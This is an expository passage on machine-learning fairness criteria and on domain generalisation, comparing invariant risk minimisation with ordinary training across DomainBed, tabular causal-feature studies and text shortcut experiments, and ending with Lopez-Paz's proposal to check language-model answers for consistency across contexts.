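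The experiments found no such benefit. Jones and colleagues used five sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with age, sex, race or skin type as the sensitive attribute. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and attribute in 660 training runs. With the data split randomly into training and test sets, adversarially removing group information gave lower or about equal accuracy for both groups in all 11 combinations.

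To study the third aim, Jones and colleagues biased one group's training data by corrupting the images, dropping some examples to change how common the disease was, or changing some of the labels. They then tested on unaltered data. Removing information about the group helped only when the images had been corrupted and a network could easily identify the group from the image. In the other cases it brought little benefit, and where the group was hard to identify it often reduced accuracy substantially. They suggest that signs of the group and signs of the disease are then difficult to separate, so removing the first damages the second.

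These results come from artificial biases. A realistic test would need biased training data and unbiased test data, but as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

### When the labels are biased

Sufficiency treats the recorded outcome as the truth. In the toxicity study, the outcome is an annotator's judgement, and Adragna and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to call a comment toxic if it involves certain demographic groups. If annotators do this on every forum, the link between the group and the label is stable, and a method that looks for stable relations has no basis for discarding it. A score that satisfies sufficiency would then predict the annotators' judgement equally well for each group and reproduce their bias.

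Creager and colleagues warn that perhaps no learning algorithm can correct an unfair choice of target. They cite work by Obermeyer and colleagues on a widely used health care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a substitute for their medical needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, although the score predicted costs about equally well for both. The remedy in such a case is to predict a better measure of need.

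Demographic parity is less exposed to this problem because checking whether prediction rates are equal doesn't require labels. If the 20% repayment rate in the loan example came from unreliable records, the minimum error of 0.3 would partly measure disagreement with those records. But a model that satisfies parity still uses the labels to decide whom to select within each group, so it can choose the wrong people even when approval rates are equal.

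### Equality that makes people worse off

In the loan example, a lender can reach demographic parity by approving only 100 of the 400 applicants in group A who have a score of 90%. Both groups then have a 12.5% approval rate. But the lender has turned away 300 people in group A, 270 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in group B has gained. Critics call this *levelling down*. The lender could instead approve 300 more people in group B, but 270 of them would default.

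Equal risk has the same weakness, since a model can satisfy it by making more mistakes in the group that was easier to predict. Jones and colleagues argue that this is probably unacceptable in medical diagnosis, where a worse diagnosis for one patient does not help another. The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, as in university admissions, because a place that one applicant loses goes to someone else.

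*Minimax fairness* avoids levelling down by minimising the error of the worst-off group, as group distributionally robust optimisation does for environments. It permits a difference between groups if removing it wouldn't help the group with the higher error. It can still greatly increase other groups' error to reduce the worst-off group's error slightly, particularly if the worst-off group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

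### Choosing a criterion for a decision

Concealing the group suits a data owner who must release records to companies it can't monitor and who objects to any difference in prediction rates, such as in who sees a job advertisement. It doesn't suit a hospital that wants accurate diagnoses, because diseases are more common in some groups. A doctor who uses a risk score to decide on treatment needs sufficiency, so that they can respond to a 30% risk in the same way for every patient. When a moderator deletes comments, the main harm may be the removal of harmless ones, and equal error rates address this directly if the labels are trustworthy.

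Invariance across forums or hospitals is instead meant to keep a model reliable in a new place. It also makes the model fairer if the link between group and label varies between the training environments.

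## Results on benchmarks and with language models

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) clearly beat ordinary training (ERM) mostly in experiments where researchers had deliberately reversed a misleading feature's correlation with the label in the test data. IRM has had much less success on data without this deliberate reversal.

### Nine methods under one protocol

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, compared nine methods under the same conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using a test suite called DomainBed.

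The suite has seven image datasets. Two contain altered digits: Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits. Terra Incognita contains the wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues' cameras, and PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photograph collections, while Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other kinds of picture. The protocol works as follows:

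1. Hold back one environment for the test, and set aside 20% of the data in each environment for choosing settings.
2. Train each method on the remaining environments 20 times, with random choices of settings such as the penalty weight.
3. Use a fixed rule to select one of the 20 models, and measure its accuracy in the environment held back.
4. Do the same for every other environment, then repeat the whole study twice with new random choices.

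This required training 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracies for the models that did best on held-out data from the training environments. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 85.7% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 84.4% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
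| Group DRO | 52.0% | 84.1% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 86.0% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 84.6% | 48.4% | 38.4% | 66.4% |
| DANN within classes | 51.9% | 82.8% | 47.6% | 38.9% | 66.1% |

No method beat ERM by as much as a point on average. IRM scored lower than ERM almost entirely because of DomainNet, and on the other six datasets its average was only 0.2 points below ERM's. Krueger and colleagues reported 85.8% for V-REx on PACS, which is within the margin of error of ERM's score. Methods that match features did about as well as IRM, so these results don't favour either invariant mechanisms or invariant representations.

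Ordinary training also scored 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best published results for any method on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and recolouring. Random recolouring makes colour less useful for prediction, so what they call ordinary training already discourages the use of some nuisance variables. They add that earlier methods might improve with the same techniques.

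### Choosing settings without the test data

Many earlier papers did not explain how their settings were chosen, so the choice may have relied on the test data. On Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing settings matters more than the method.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | 34.2% | 36.3% |
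| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The score of 52% is close to the expected score of a model that uses whichever feature works better in training. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments, and shape matches it 75% of the time in all three. When the 10% environment is part of the training data, shape is the better feature, and the model scores about 75% in the test. When the 10% environment is used for testing, colour is the better feature in training, and the model scores about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%. IRM may produce a model that relies on shape in all three cases, but selecting models by their accuracy in the training environments will favour one that uses colour.

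With only two training environments, the rule in the middle row leaves each trial model just one to train on, so IRM cannot compare environments.

Choosing both methods' settings on the test environment raises IRM's average over the seven datasets to 69.2%, slightly above ERM's 68.9%. This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM is ahead by 1.8 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Every such choice relies on an assumption about how new environments will differ from the old ones, and this is also the method's main assumption.

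### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Not all researchers have followed this advice. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports its DomainBed results with settings chosen using data from the test environment. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites DomainBed as evidence that earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation.

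Some newer methods beat ERM, but IRM does not. In the PACS results of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8%, IRM 81.1% and CORAL 83.5%. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across environments, scores 85.5%, and SAGM, another gradient-based method, scores 86.4%. Their leads over ERM, 1.7 and 2.6 points, are small compared with the differences between test environments. ERM scores 95.9% on photographs and 77.1% on sketches.

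The advantage of a method can also depend on how much of the network it trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its causal method led by about two to four points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home when the pretrained network was kept fixed. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This test covered only the easiest of the four PACS environments, so the method might still help with sketches.

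*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a problem that affects all these comparisons. The definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretraining, but the networks start from weights pretrained on a large image collection, and a supposedly new environment may resemble images in that collection. The uncertainty is greater for the CLIP work described earlier, because CLIP's training images probably include many paintings and sketches.

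### Failures in the features and in the classifier

An accuracy score does not reveal which part of a model failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, compare four error rates to find out:

- the trained model's error in the training environments
- the lowest error in the new environment that any linear classifier could reach with the same features
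- the error there of a linear classifier fitted to the training and new environments together
- the trained model's actual error there

Suppose these rates are 2%, 5%, 6% and 30%. The features still separate the classes in the new environment, and a single classifier could work almost everywhere, but training chose a different one. If the rates were 2%, 28%, 29% and 30% instead, no linear classifier could help much in the new environment, because the features no longer separate the classes there. A large jump between the second and third rates means the classes are separable in the new environment but lie in different places from before, as with the encoder that reversed the labels.

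Galstyan and colleagues tested several methods on a version of Colored MNIST in which every environment has its own colour for each digit. Most methods, including ERM, learned features that looked similar across the training environments but were easy to distinguish from those in a new environment. The error in the new environment was usually above 80%, even though the features still separated the classes there, so the failure came from how the features were aligned and from the choice of classifier. One method avoided this with a kernel penalty on information about the environment. Its error was 9% at the right penalty strength, but a stronger penalty also destroyed useful features.

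The results were different on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The features became similar across all the hospitals during training, even with ERM. But in the models that did well, the largest part of the error came from features that failed to separate tumours from healthy tissue at a new hospital. Matching the features more closely would not have restored the information needed to separate them.

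Galstyan and colleagues then replaced the learned features with features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained only a linear classifier on them. With these features, ERM's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, even though the features differed clearly between hospitals. IRM's error was 8.1%. A linear classifier also fitted to the test hospital's data had an error of 6.2%, so the choice of classifier could account for only about 1.5 points of ERM's remaining error.

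This result shows that a model can work at a new hospital even when its features differ between hospitals. Keeping the features fixed may not have caused the improvement, because the new network also had a different design and had learned from many more kinds of image. The improvement was much smaller at the other new hospital, where the error fell from 16.4% to 13.8%. The accuracies at the two hospitals were practically uncorrelated during training, so a developer could not have used accuracy at one to choose settings for the other.

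### Causal features in sixteen tables

It is hard to know whether IRM has found causal features in images, but tables of named variables allow a more direct test. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the features using published research and expert advice, trained models on different groups of features, and tested the models in a new environment.

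One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Nastl and Hardt labelled education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal features. A broader group of "arguably causal" features added obesity, diet and others that may affect diabetes but may also change because of it. They labelled high blood pressure and heart disease anti-causal, because diabetes increases the risk of both.

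Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in the new environment in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also usually lost no more accuracy than the causal models did when tested there. The causal models lost less accuracy in the task of predicting death in hospital, but only because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them.

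IRM, V-REx and three related methods search for invariance across training environments. Eight tasks had enough environments to use them, and none of the five methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned causes in only one.

They also checked whether their conclusions depended on mistakes in sorting the features. They trained models on 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and there was only one task in which any subset did significantly better than the full set. That task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, and the better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested. This skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support selecting causal features either.

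Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the result does not contradict the theorems about causal predictors. Those theorems assume that the data include all the direct causes, that the mechanism for the target stays fixed, and that changes to the other variables may be arbitrarily large. In the hospital mortality task, the causal group contained five of 7,491 features, which are almost certainly not all the causes of death. Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features works. If environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the relation of the outcome to all the features is fixed, the best predictor in one environment is the best in every other.

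### A dispute over which features are stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features in Nastl and Hardt's study did not behave as causal theory requires. In three tasks with large gaps between the causal and full models, many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. Many of the other features had nearly the same relation to the target in every environment, so a model that used them gained accuracy at little risk. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features or that unrecorded variables influenced both the features and the target.

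Another explanation is that the effect of a real cause may vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Causal theory allows for this, since the effect of class size may depend on other causes, such as the supply of good teachers. But if researchers count a feature as causal only when its relation to the target is stable, no dataset could show that causal features generalise badly.

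Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal model wins. In a version with one feature of each kind,

Y = a·X + s·b·R + noise

They call X causal and R non-causal. The strength s is 1 in training and may change in the test. If X and R are independent, and R and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared errors with enough training data are:

| s in the test | Model with X and R | Model with X only |
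|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + b² |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.25b² | 1 + 0.25b² |
| 0 | 1 + b² | 1 |
| −1 | 1 + 4b² | 1 + b² |

The model with both features does better than the model without R until R's effect on Y has halved. A misleading correlation is therefore still worth using if it changes only moderately. However, the equation does not quite represent the dispute, because it makes R a cause of Y with an unstable effect. The simulation supports leaving out unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

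### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks contain only moderate changes of this kind and so can't show the benefit of removing spurious features. Their evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. When researchers plot many models' accuracy in the training environments against their accuracy in a new one, the points often lie near a rising line, so the models that do best in training also do best in the new environment.

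If a spurious feature is harmful, models that do better in training should do worse in the test. On Colored MNIST, this happens as models rely more on colour. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues give a condition under which a dataset can test for harmful spurious features: the spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment, or become weak enough relative to the noise. They prove that training and test accuracy should not rise together under such conditions, yet they found that the two did so in most of the leading benchmarks.

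Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed in 2020 that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed where the relation between image and label changes between environments. In the other datasets, the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for each one. A large network with access to all the information in the image may therefore have little to gain from IRM.

This weakens DomainBed as evidence against IRM, but it is not evidence that IRM works on natural data. A rising line may mean that a benchmark is badly designed, or that harmful reversals are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations abruptly. Such tests would help distinguish these explanations.

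There is some evidence that averages conceal harmful correlations in existing data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. They found such groups in several benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test examples. Because the search was designed to find these groups, their existence alone is not very surprising. The examples in a group also had recognisable content in common, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the best-scoring models could do poorly in a new environment made up mostly of such cases.

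*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one dataset designed to contain spurious correlations often do poorly on another. It also found that some of these benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. A good score on Waterbirds may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work well elsewhere.

The type of spurious feature seems to explain some of these differences. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods can remove a simple feature whose correlation changes strongly, such as the colour in Colored MNIST, more easily than the subtle and complex differences in DomainBed. The amount of data matters too. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples, but only by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

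Gains can be much larger when a simple correlation dominates the training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA. DANN and other matching methods did poorly on the same tests, and some methods did worse than ERM. The successful method does not match feature distributions but, unlike IRM, it uses a few unlabelled examples from the target environment.

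### Different kinds of shortcut in text

Results with language follow the same pattern. In a November 2026 study that adapted Colored MNIST to text, Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage when the differences between texts were natural. In one earlier study, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how often a known bias appeared.

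The accuracies given earlier for each task came from tests in which the label determined an inserted word. In the tests with a hidden common cause, a random bit influenced the label, and an inserted word indicated the bit's value. The word was wrong 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test. In the tests with biased selection, the researchers inserted no words and instead selected texts so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. The table gives test accuracies.

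| Task | Hidden common cause: ERM | Hidden common cause: IRMv1 | Biased selection: ERM | Biased selection: IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 50.1% | 63.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| What is a news article about? | 24.4% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Is a film a thriller or a romance? | 62.2% | 69.1% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in every case. Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped more of the labels at random, which made the real content of the texts a less reliable predictor of the label. ERM then relied more on the shortcut, while IRMv1 changed little.

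The researchers added 25% label noise to the test with biographies, so it was less natural than it might seem beside the tests that used inserted words. IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% for pairs of professions with similar biographies, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for dissimilar pairs. It did not always remove the dependence on gender. Accuracy in telling attorneys from paralegals rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

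In the experiment with actors' names, the extra robustness came with lower accuracy even on film reviews without an inserted name. IRMv1 with a penalty weight of 100 scored 71.6% on these, compared with 75.9% for ERM, so it is the better choice only if misleading names are common enough.

All these experiments trained only the last layer, so the comparison is fair because both methods had the same features and the same number of adjustable weights. But developers usually train the whole network, and Grunenwald and colleagues warn that a large network may satisfy the IRMv1 penalty without learning anything more stable.

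Success against one shortcut may not carry over to others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' accuracy on several test sets, each of which differs from the training data in its own way. After controlling for accuracy on in-distribution data, accuracy on two of these sets can be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

Training against many kinds of shortcut may help models avoid new ones. Yang and colleagues trained two vision-language models on photographs with misleading contexts and tested them on kinds of misleading context absent from the training data. Accuracy on these tests rose as the training set covered more kinds, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. The models may have learned to rely less on context even where it was useful.

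### Looking for what different contexts have in common

In *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), Lopez-Paz blames the limited evidence that IRM outperforms ERM on both the difficulty of the optimisation and the small amount of information in a label. A label for one of the seven classes in PACS conveys at most 2.8 bits, and a yes-or-no label at most one.

Lopez-Paz thinks language models offer a better opportunity, because their answers can include the reasoning behind them. An image classifier that answers "waterbird" gives no sign of whether it used the bird or the background. A language model might write that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water, which exposes the shortcut. He acknowledges that this helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

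His wider argument concerns the training of language models, which learn to give high probability to the text in their training data. If that text repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model would learn to say so. A person would instead check whether newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers agree. Lopez-Paz takes such agreement across independent sources as better evidence of truth than frequency in one source, and proposes a similar check for language models:

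1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question once from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what all the answers have in common, and use that as the final answer.
4. Optionally, train the model on the question and the final answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

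The existing technique *self-consistency* also compares several answers, but it samples them all from the same question in the same context and takes a majority vote. This removes random mistakes but not those caused by the context. If a leading phrase in the question makes the model wrong 70% of the time, a vote among 100 answers will almost certainly be wrong. Changing the phrase could expose the mistake.

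Lopez-Paz's procedure searches for an answer that stays the same when only the context of a question changes, whereas IRM lets the answers differ between environments. The procedure is closer to the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, in which changing a nuisance variable must not change the prediction. It has the same limitation, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every context.

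Lopez-Paz recognises that contexts drawn from one model can't reveal an error that runs through its entire training data, such as the claim about Berlin if every source repeated it. He suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments as additional environments. With too many contexts, however, the only thing the answers share may be too vague to be useful. He only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments with it.

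Lopez-Paz also discusses the *scaling hypothesis* as the main argument against his view. According to this hypothesis, a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment and would not need a separate principle of invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues took a similar view in their analysis of IRM, where they expected ERM to do just as well once the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always have to work partly outside their training data. His reply shows that some gap will remain, but not that it will be large enough to matter or that his procedure would reduce it.
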